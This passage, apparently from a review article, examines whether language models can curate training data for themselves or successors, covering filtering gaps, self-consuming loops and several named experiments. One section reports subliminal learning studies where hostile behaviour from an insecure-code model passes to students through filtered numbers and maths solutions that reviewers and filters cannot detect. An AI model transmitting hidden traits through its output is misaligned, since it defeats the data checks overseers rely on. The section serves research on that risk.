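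Adding real pictures prevented this. With two-thirds real data and one-third selected output, the classes stayed about equally common, and the average reward rose before levelling off. The proof that a loop stays close to its real data requires a stricter limit. Selected output must make up less than 1/*K* of the mix, where *K* is the number of options per choice, so less than a quarter when people choose among four images. Real data also helps less when the selector is malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that limited amounts of real data did not undo the effect of such selection on CIFAR-10.

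### Whether a model judges better than it writes

In nearly all of these experiments, the selection drew on something that the generator didn't have.

| Experiment | Information from outside the generator |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalues (Feng and colleagues) | Correct eigenvalues |
| News summaries, best selection (Feng and colleagues) | Human-written summaries |
| News summaries, self-selection (Feng and colleagues) | Additional news articles |
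| Mathematics and code (Amin and colleagues) | Answer key and program tests |
| Handwritten digits (Yi and colleagues) | A verifier trained on up to 60,000 real images |
| CIFAR-10 pictures (Ferbach and colleagues) | A separately trained classifier |

A model that filters its own text with no such help can still gain if it judges better than it writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this directly. If *J* is the average score of a model's answers, the generation-verification gap for a generator *g* and a verifier *v* is

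$$\text{gap}(g, v) = J(g \text{ after filtering by } v) - J(g)$$

In the opening example, where filtering raised accuracy from 60 to 75%, the gap is 15 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement. If every question were equally hard, the relative gap would be 15/40, or 37.5%.

Song and colleagues used base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked them itself. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", much as in Ask-LLM. In others, the model explained its reasoning before grading, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

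On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from most of these methods. For larger models, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute, at least when the model explained its reasoning. When the team paired different models, a stronger verifier increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it because its remaining errors were harder to spot.

The type of task mattered even more. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers raised that by less than one percentage point. If a model doesn't know who won a prize, it usually can't recognise the right name either. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing even on Sudoku, so filtering helps only if the model can carry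 out the check.

The gap also shrank with repeated training. After two or three rounds on self-selected answers to mathematics problems, it was close to zero for both large and small models. The chance that at least one of many answers was right had also fallen, which suggests that the models had stopped producing rare right answers that they couldn't recognise as right. Part of the first round's apparent gain came from learning to put answers in the format the test required.

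Combining checks with different blind spots can help. For the largest Qwen2 model, three ways of checking each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65 points, without any outside information.

Newer measurements are more favourable to self-judgement on facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the invented facts before they lost the ability to recognise them. So for a period, a model could usefully judge statements it can't yet write reliably.

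Davidson and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in commercial models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When it judged scores it was shown, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and 12% of the incorrect ones. With *p* = 0.5, *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.12, the filtering formula predicts that 87% of accepted answers would be correct. This is probably too optimistic for self-curation, because the researchers had made up the incorrect scores. A model is more likely to accept its own wrong answers, since they were plausible enough for it to write. That may be why Song and colleagues, who had models check their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia.

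Facts that change are particularly difficult to judge. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models stated only the new version but accepted both as true. Even a judge that had learned the update could therefore let outdated statements through. More reasoning before each answer did not improve overall accuracy at checking facts. Smaller versions of the commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, which makes them less suitable as inexpensive filters, since a filter needs to reject false statements.

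### What a judge of single documents cannot see

A judge that scores one document at a time can't detect that the last thousand it accepted were nearly identical. Counting topics or comparing documents can reveal that kind of problem. A less visible problem is that training on one model's output can pass that model's traits to another, even when nothing in the text refers to them.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs in a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. In the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the owl instruction showed no such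 change.

Harmful behaviour passed through in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. This model then wrote number sequences, and the team removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. After training on the rest, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls.

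In the experiment closest to self-curation, the insecure-code model wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and the team removed any that had a wrong answer or showed signs of bad intent. A model trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful or hostile answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls. Amin and colleagues also kept only correct solutions when they improved Gemma. A filter can do this well, and a model trained on the filtered solutions can still pick up other traits of the model that wrote them.

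Cloud and colleagues prompted language models to look for the traits in the data and read many examples themselves, but neither method worked reliably. They think the signal lies in statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader but affect a network with nearly the same weights.

A simplified version of their proof shows why shared weights matter. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turns the original model into the teacher, the model that writes the data. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original's by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. The student, a copy of the original, takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference. Its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

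$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, *J* is different for each and the argument fails. In the number experiments, traits passed only between models with the same starting weights, with the possible exception of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share theirs.

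A new model pre-trained from random weights doesn't meet this condition. A model that continues training on its own filtered text does, as does a fresh copy of the same base model trained on another copy's output. Self-curation often takes one of these two forms, so it may be more exposed to this effect than filtering text from an unrelated writer.

The strength of the effect in ordinary training is uncertain. Nature Asia reports that Cloud's team considers traits such as a favourite animal simplistic. The main dispute is over the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights fixed. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues review the debate in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) and note that the effect disappeared in the LoRA paper's experiments when all the weights were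 trained. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results with GPT-4.1 don't settle whether the effect depends on LoRA.

Vo and colleagues also used LoRA to follow the owl preference through ten generations. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 examples that named the owl, and each later generation was a fresh copy of the base model trained only on its predecessor's numbers. When asked to choose an animal, the first model always mentioned owls. The next generation did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the base model never did in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the team chose two of the three chains partly for how much of their output passed the filter.

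The tenth generation stopped mentioning owls when the team removed its usual system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, but measurements inside the network still showed a shift toward the owl-loving models. A test of behaviour under one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student can pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, which a test for the original trait may also miss.

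Useful abilities can also pass through the filter. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a second model trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. Someone who saw only the filtered text and the higher score might credit the judge with an improvement that came from the hidden influence of the model that wrote the text.

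Better filters may not solve the problem. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, doesn't reliably filter out subliminal learning. Having an unrelated model write the data may not fully solve the problem either. Vo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different architectures.

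## Experiments in which models curate the data of later models

Several teams have built loops in which a model selects training data for its successor, and they often call the result self-improvement. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as an automated process in which a model improves repeatedly without continuous human supervision, and they allow the process to include outside teacher models and verifiers. This definition suits engineers who want to save human labour, but it is too broad to settle whether a model's own judgement can improve its successors, because a loop can meet it while getting all its new information from a stronger model. Answering that question requires tracing where each loop's new information came from.

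### Human answers and model-written instructions

In 2023, base language models could continue a text but were bad at following instructions. Developers need pairs of instructions and good answers to teach them this, and people take a long time to write such pairs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, assumed that the web already contains many good answers to unwritten instructions, and that a model could write those instructions.

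"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" (Li et al., 2023) fine-tuned two copies of Meta's LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. One copy learned to answer instructions, and the other learned to guess the instruction from the answer. The second copy wrote an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from a web crawl, and the first rated every resulting pair's quality from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a new model on the best pairs and the original 3,200, had it rate all the candidates again, and trained the final model on the new selection of 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the candidates.

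A 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at following instructions as the team added more selected pairs to its training data, but unselected pairs didn't help, however many they added. The final 65-billion-parameter model beat text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in 83.7% of comparisons graded by GPT-4. LIMA and Guanaco, which other teams had built on the same LLaMA model with human-written examples, beat text-davinci-003 in 62.7% and 71.8% of comparisons. Human graders had roughly the same preferences as GPT-4.

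The judge was an earlier model in the same line, so this was self-curation in the narrow sense. Outside information came from the 3,200 human examples and the web passages, which people had written. GPT-4 graded the finished models but had no part in training them. The judge's task was also fairly easy, since spotting an instruction that doesn't fit its passage requires no outside knowledge.

The judging improved between rounds. A researcher labelled 250 pairs, a fifth of them good, and the second-round judge identified the good ones more accurately than the first-round judge. Training on its selection also gave a higher win rate. Both judges' selections helped although neither judge was very precise, as one would expect if a judge only has to accept good examples more often than bad ones. Li and colleagues stopped after two rounds, so the experiment can't show where the improvement would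 have levelled off.

The judge may also have selected pairs for resembling its own training examples. Instructions averaged 352 characters among all candidates, 115 among the selected pairs and 148 in the human-written set. Long instructions may often have been bad, in which case the preference for shorter ones was sensible, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

It is also doubtful that the final model learned much about the world. It scored 59.0% on the MMLU exam questions, against 54.8% for the base model, but the base model scored 63.4% when the prompt included five worked examples. Most of this gain therefore probably came from better access to knowledge the model already had.

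Later work mostly moved further from human text. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* uses a language model to rewrite the web passages into better answers, and training on these led to higher win rates than training on the original method's data. In *I-SHEEP* (2024), a model repeatedly improves itself from scratch, and how much it can improve depends closely on its size and on how it assesses itself. This fits the finding by Song and colleagues that small models gain little from checking their own answers.

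### Keeping rejected data within reach

Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, ran more rounds, with images and captions instead of instructions. They trained CLIP models, which turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, *h* with subscripts *x* and *y*. Training makes the lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture. The filter's score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

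$$s(x,y) = \frac{h_x \cdot h_y}{\|h_x\|\,\|h_y\|}$$

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The method uses the same measure of agreement for training and filtering, and doesn't involve prompting the model for a judgement, so it is closer to a perplexity filter than to Ask-LLM.

The data came from DataComp, a benchmark for selecting image-caption pairs from the web. The team could still download 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the benchmark's smallest version. A new model trained on all of them for a while, then scored every pair and marked the top 30% as probably clean. The team added a second copy of the marked pairs to the full dataset and drew the next round's training examples from this mixture. After eight rounds, the model had seen 102.4 million examples, counting repeats.

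Since the marked pairs have twice the usual weight, their share of the mixture is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{2 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.46$$

The other 70% of the dataset still supplies 54% of the examples. The team keeps this data because a low score can mean either that the caption is wrong or that it is right but still too difficult for the model, like the Latin name of a rare beetle. An early model can't tell these cases apart. If the team discarded both, no later model could learn the beetle's name. With the pair kept in, the model may learn it in round three and mark it as clean in round four.

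Keeping the full dataset also limits repetition. A model that trains for 102.4 million examples on only the top 30% of pairs trains on each pair about 30 times. When the team did this with pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP, the average score on 38 tasks was 17.3, compared with 19.0 for training on the full dataset. Adding the full dataset back to the selected pairs raised the average to 19.6.

Another safeguard is that every round starts again from the original dataset, so a marked pair is never more than twice as likely to appear as an unmarked one, even after a hundred rounds. In the loops that Ferbach and colleagues studied, by contrast, the selector's preference compounded from round to round.

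To test whether the filters improved from round to round, the team also trained a series of models from scratch. Each model after the first was trained on only the 30% of pairs that the previous model scored highest.

| Model | Filter | Examples seen | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | None | 12.8M | 13.5 |
| Round 2 | Round 1 model | 12.8M | 14.6 |
| Round 3 | Round 2 model | 12.8M | 15.4 |
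| Round 4 | Round 3 model | 12.8M | 15.6 |
| Comparison | OpenAI's CLIP | 12.8M | 15.8 |
| Longer run | None | 51.2M | 18.4 |

The scores rose in every round, by 1.1 points, then 0.8, then 0.2. By round four, the self-selected data was almost as good as data selected by a larger model that OpenAI had trained separately. But the series was a poor use of computation, because the four models processed 51.2 million examples in total, and a single model that processed as many unfiltered examples scored 18.4.

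This is why the main method keeps training one model instead of starting again. Its gains are smaller. The average score was 19.2 with 30% of pairs marked and 19.5 with 40%, against 19.0 without filtering. The standard deviations are about 1, so these differences could be noise. Results on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, are more convincing, with accuracy rising from 9.0% to 9.6% and a standard deviation of 0.1. A new model trained from the start on the final mixture reached 9.9%, so the benefit came from the choice of data, not the order in which the model saw it.

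The trained filter also worked on data it had never seen. On a new set of 12.8 million pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 7.4% without filtering, 8.1% with OpenAI's CLIP as the filter, and 8.6% with the self-filtered model as the filter. Both filters used the same mixing method. None of these comparisons includes the computation used for scoring.

This loop uses no outside model or trusted reference set, which makes it unusually clean evidence that a model can improve its own data. However, the image-caption pairs came from the web, not from the model, and the model can check each caption against its picture, as when a caption says "two dogs on a beach" and the picture shows a kettle. A plain text that gives the wrong date for a battle comes with no paired evidence that could expose the mistake.

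### Filtering a shrinking corpus

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes a loop for text that lacks the safeguard of the image experiment, because rejected documents never return. The aim is to remove harmful content. A developer trains a model on the whole corpus, has it score every document against written rules about what is acceptable, and removes those that score too high for harm. A new model trained on the remaining documents then filters them again. If *C* with subscript *n* is the corpus after *n* rounds and *M* with subscript *n* is the model trained on it, then

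$$C_{n+1} = \{d \in C_n : \text{harm}(M_n, d) < \tau\}$$

where τ is the threshold.

The idea extends results from filtering training data once. Young cites a report by Anthropic that removing text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced harmful capabilities by 33% while preserving general performance. Young also cites work by O'Brien and colleagues in which the protection from filtering withstood attempts to undo it by fine-tuning. The proposal itself is theoretical and is supported by three formal results.

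The most general result is that the loop must converge, because each round can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. This holds for any filter, including one that deletes documents at random, and the loop can end with an empty corpus. Young calls the final corpus "self-consistent" because a model trained on it would remove none of its documents. An empty corpus meets that condition trivially, and a corpus of propaganda might also meet it if a model trained on propaganda rates it as harmless. Young acknowledges that the guarantee covers self-consistency and not agreement with human values.

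According to the proof, the loop also converges within as many rounds as there are documents. This assumes that once a round removes nothing, no later round will remove anything. But training starts from random weights, so two models trained on the same corpus may disagree about a borderline page, and a later round could remove documents after an earlier one removed none. Such disagreements accumulate, so if each new model wrongly rejects a random 2% of the remaining good documents, ten rounds permanently remove about 18% of the original good documents.

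Young's second result is that harmful content decays exponentially. If every round removes a share *p* of what is left, the share remaining after *n* rounds is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.5, less than 0.1% would remain after ten rounds. Young argues that this needs only a filter of constant quality rather than one that improves. But a filter that never changes removes nothing the second time, because every document still in the corpus has already passed it. To remove half of what remains, the second model has to catch half of the documents that the first one missed. The formula therefore assumes that each model's errors are independent of the earlier models' errors. Models trained on nearly the same text with the same rules are likely to share many errors, and documents that they all miss stay in the corpus indefinitely.

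Young's discussion of limitations is more careful. It allows for diminishing returns, giving the example of a first round that catches 80% of harmful documents and a second that catches half of the rest, for a total of 90%. Two rounds would then be worthwhile, but experiments need to test whether the second model would catch that half.

The third result concerns what the filter costs in useful text. Let *S* be the share of harmful documents removed, *K* the share of useful documents kept, *U* the set of useful documents, and *B* the documents that are both useful and harmful, such as a chemistry text that could help a poisoner. Young's theorem states that

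$$K \ge 1 - S\,\frac{|B|}{|U|}$$

A small example shows that this is false. Suppose there are 100 useful documents and 10 harmful ones, with 5 documents in both groups, and the filter removes exactly those 5. The filter has removed half of the harmful documents, so *S* is 0.5. By the theorem, at least 1 − 0.5 × 0.05, or 97.5%, of the useful documents should remain, but only 95% do. The proof is meant to cover the worst case, in which every removed document is useful, but it counts useful documents among the removed ones only in their average proportion.

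Dropping *S* repairs the bound if the filter removes only harmful documents. Such a filter can lose at most all of *B*, so at least 95% of the useful documents survive in this example. But real filters often wrongly remove harmless, useful documents too, and in this loop those mistakes are permanent. If a filter removes 20 such documents and no harmful ones, *S* is zero, and Young's formula then implies that nothing useful is lost.

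As a gentler alternative to removing documents, Young suggests changing how often they appear. In each round, the current model compares documents in pairs, and each document's weight is multiplied by the share of comparisons it wins. The effect is small in one round but compounds over many. If one document always wins 60% of its comparisons and another always wins 40%, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, or about 58 over ten rounds.

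A clear practical advantage of the proposal is that people can read samples of the final corpus, whereas they can't read a network's weights. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen documents and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain nearly a million harmful ones. Reviewers would also miss harm that arises only from combining documents, and Young points out that repeated filtering may select for this kind of harm, since it removes everything that looks harmful alone.

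Nobody seems to have run the experiment, although Young suggests that a medium-sized model and five to ten rounds would be enough. No published study seems to have had a language model filter its own pre-training corpus for quality over several generations, either. Meta took a single step of this kind when it used Llama 2 to label text for Llama 3, but no published comparison shows what that step contributed.

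Researchers would have to test experimentally whether a model that has rarely seen harmful text can still recognise it. Young expects such text to stand out to the model as unusual. If that is wrong, each round would produce a worse filter than the last, and the self-improvement loop would stall or drift.

### A quality filter over ten generations

At least one multi-generation experiment has used a language model to filter text that models wrote themselves. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran self-consumption loops for ten generations with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers then trained the original base model on them to produce the next generation. Because every generation started from the same base weights, damage could pass from one to the next only through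 the text.

In one version of the loop the team kept all the text, in another they kept a random 70%, and in a third they kept the 70% that a larger model, Llama-2-13B, scored highest. The larger model scored passages on whether a reader could extract answers from them, whether their statements were consistent with each other, and whether their meaning survived summarising.

The main outcome was how regularly a text expresses similar meanings in similar forms. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same structure. The team measured how far apart many sentences were in meaning and in form, then calculated the correlation between the two distances. Without a filter, the correlation rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Random filtering did not prevent the fall, but the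 quality filter sustained the correlation.

The random filter discarded the same amount of text as the larger model's filter, so the difference must come from which passages the larger model chose. That model was an outside judge almost twice the size of the generators, so the result is more about outside help than self-curation. The team reports that the effect also held in a check with Flan-T5-XL, which is smaller than either generator and comes from a different family. This makes it less likely that the filter merely favoured its own family's style.

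The bigger limitation is that none of the three tests checks whether a passage is factually accurate. Successive models could keep writing regular, consistent sentences while getting more dates and names wrong. Still, the experiment shows that selection by a language model can slow at least part of the decline.

### Judging text while a model trains

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a judge model during pre-training. They took a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters that had completed ordinary pre-training and trained it further. At each step the model read the beginning of a document and wrote 16 continuations of 128 tokens each. A stronger model judged them, in some versions alongside the original continuation or a rewrite of it. The model was then trained with direct preference optimization to make the best continuation more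 likely relative to the worst.

The team ran this separately for quality, factuality and safety. The table compares the results with the starting model and with ordinary training on the same corpus. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model, so the starting model itself scores 50.

| Goal | Starting model | Ordinary further training | Training with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
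| Quality | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The paper's headline gains of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety are measured against the starting model. Compared with ordinary further training, the gains are 31% in factuality and 21% in safety.

One of the controls showed model collapse. When the team trained the model on a single continuation of its own, without a judge, its quality score fell to 2.0 and it wrote meaningless sequences of words or symbols. Its safety score rose to 99.5, because gibberish is harmless. The decline in quality was far more severe than in the OLMo 2 experiment. When a judge chose among 16 continuations, training on the model's own text improved both quality and safety. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, since preference training uses bad continuations as examples of what to avoid, but it relies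 on the judge to distinguish good continuations from bad ones.

Rewriting mattered much less. The version with the highest safety score, 91.1, used the original continuation and 16 continuations from the model itself. Adding a rewrite lowered the score to 88.9. Training on rewrites alone, without a judge, raised safety to 86.5 but quality only to 52.7.

In a harder test, the team trained models from random weights for 21,000 steps. A model trained the ordinary way won 1.3% of quality comparisons with the fully trained Llama. Training with a judge that chose between a rewrite and the model's own continuation raised this to 32.4%. The judge mostly chose the rewrites at first, but picked the model's own text more often as the model improved.

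The plan is for each finished model to help train its successor, but the experiment used judges that were newer and stronger than the model they trained, so "self-improving" describes the plan better than the experiment. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model about 86 times as large as the model being trained, judged quality and factuality. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters judged safety. Before fine-tuning, it performed close to chance on the team's validation tests. It scored above 90% after the team trained it on examples that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had labelled or deliberately spoiled.

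Much of the improvement may therefore be distillation, in which a small model acquires abilities from a larger one. Tan and colleagues dispute this because their 1.4-billion-parameter model did better on safety and quality than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. But that base model lacked the judge's instruction and safety training, so the small model could have outperformed it even if all its gains came from the judge. A better test would use a finished version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model as the judge.

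Human text also supplied outside information. The factuality judge was given the document's original continuation and used it as the main reference for what was true. This resembles the automatic checks in mathematics, which compare a model's answer with a known one, except that the original continuation covered only what the document's author wrote.

GPT-OSS-120B judged quality during training and also graded the finished models with the same prompt, so part of the 86.3% may reflect a model that had learned to produce what GPT-OSS-120B scores highly. When the team trained with eight continuations per step, the quality score was 84.3 with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge and 72.1 with the fine-tuned Llama. GPT-OSS-120B may also be the better judge, since training with it gave a higher average on standard benchmarks, which don't use a grader (51.1 against 49.6).

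The main result also looks more modest on these standard benchmarks, in which the model's judge played no part. Training for quality raised the average score from 47.6 to 50.8. Training for factuality raised the score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 22.4% to 27.7%.

The team also taught the small model to judge its own text by training it to imitate the Llama judge. After each continuation, the model wrote a short critique and a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". Its most likely continuations were safe 94.6% of the time. When it wrote eight continuations and used its own verdicts to choose among them, 98.2% of its choices were safe. When GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the grader, chose instead, 99.4% were safe.

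This self-judgement failed in an early version. As the model's writing became safer, more of its training examples were labelled "safe", and the model learned to give that label almost every time. On a validation set where half the examples were unsafe, it labelled fewer than 10% of all examples unsafe. The team fixed this by training only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation. Any loop in which the writer and the judge learn together could have the same problem, because as the writer improves, the judge has fewer bad examples to learn from.

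In mathematics, the team could drop the teacher in the last stage of training and reward verdicts that agreed with an automatic answer checker. The 8-billion-parameter model then used its own verdicts to choose the best of its eight answers, which raised accuracy by 2.0 to 8.6 points over the average answer on five benchmarks. Compared with a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no judge, weighting the votes by the verdicts added only 0.7 to 2.6 points. The team did not use these verdicts to build training data for a later model.

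### Searching for selection rules

A language model can also select training data without reading any of it, by writing a program that makes the selection. In *AutoData* (2026), Meng, Srikanth and colleagues gave this task to agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents had to choose 14.4 million documents, about 2.6%, from ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token English corpus that Nvidia had already curated carefully.

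An agent proposed a selection rule as a short program. The system ran it, trained a model of 125 million parameters on a sample of the chosen documents, and reported the result, which took about ten minutes per model. The agent then revised its rule. Each of the three agent models went through 200 such steps for each of two goals, for 1,200 rules in total. One goal was to predict held-out ClimbMix text well, measured in bits per byte, a measure related to perplexity, where lower is better. The other was to achieve a high Core score, the measure from DataComp-LM.

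The team compared the best rule for each goal with random sampling and three human-designed methods: the DCLM classifier, adapted to ClimbMix; a middle-band perplexity filter, the version that earlier research favours; and RegMix, which uses small test models to choose the proportions of topics. The table shows averages over three runs, with Core scores out of 100.

| Method | Bits per byte, 125M | Bits per byte, 1.3B | Core, 125M | Core, 1.3B |
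|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.9484 | 0.7055 | 10.4 | 26.1 |
| DCLM classifier | 0.9954 | 0.7499 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.9605 | 0.7267 | 9.3 | 25.4 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.7124 | 10.0 | 25.7 |
| AutoData, best rule for Core | 0.9529 | 0.7064 | 11.4 | 27.3 |
| AutoData, best rule for bits per byte | 0.9475 | 0.7065 | 10.4 | 26.5 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the DCLM classifier, the perplexity filter and RegMix all did worse than random sampling on both bits per byte and the Core score. Bits per byte is biased against them because the test text comes from ClimbMix, which a random sample resembles by construction, but the Core score has no such bias. A filter that works well on a raw crawl evidently has little left to remove from an already cleaned corpus, and it may remove useful variety instead.

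The agents' rules did slightly better. Their best Core score at the largest size was 1.2 points above random sampling, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and none of their gains in Core was statistically significant. In bits per byte, they were very slightly worse than random sampling at that size. Most of the advantage that the search had found with tiny models had therefore disappeared by 1.3 billion parameters.

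Both winning rules are cautious. The best rule for Core picks half of the documents at random, and the best rule for bits per byte picks a third at random. To choose its remaining documents, the bits per byte rule draws groups of three, adds random noise to their scores, and keeps the highest-scoring document in each group. The score combines length, variety of wording, perplexity, and the number of characters per token. Low perplexity counts for more when the wording is varied, so a page that repeats one phrase gets little credit for being easy to predict. The agents had rediscovered the need to preserve variety, which Wettig and colleagues had also found.

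Neither rule uses a language model's judgements of the documents. Meng and colleagues did have Gemini 3 Flash count factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid steps, which comes closer to checking truth than most quality prompts do. But they had these counts for only 4.48 million of the 553 million documents, fewer than the 14.4 million that a rule had to select. None of the four rules whose code they published uses the counts.

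In a separate search on the annotated documents, GPT-5.5 got its best result, 0.9502 bits per byte, when it could use only the annotations. It reached 0.9504 with perplexity alone, and random sampling gave 0.9518 with a standard deviation of 0.0008. The best annotation rule was 2.1 standard deviations better than random sampling, but chance could explain this gap because a search keeps only its best-scoring rule. If 200 rules were all as good as random sampling and their scores varied by the same standard deviation, the best of them would appear about 2.7 standard deviations better by chance. Meng and colleagues see the result as a sign that richer annotations are worth pursuing, but it is weak evidence that a model's judgement adds anything to statistics that take less compute.

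AutoData's strength is that it tests an agent's beliefs about good data by whether a model trained on that data does better on held-out text or tests, so a blind spot that hurts those results can be discovered and corrected. However, AutoData did not complete a cycle of self-improvement, because none of the models trained on the selected text, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters, went on to write the next selection rule.
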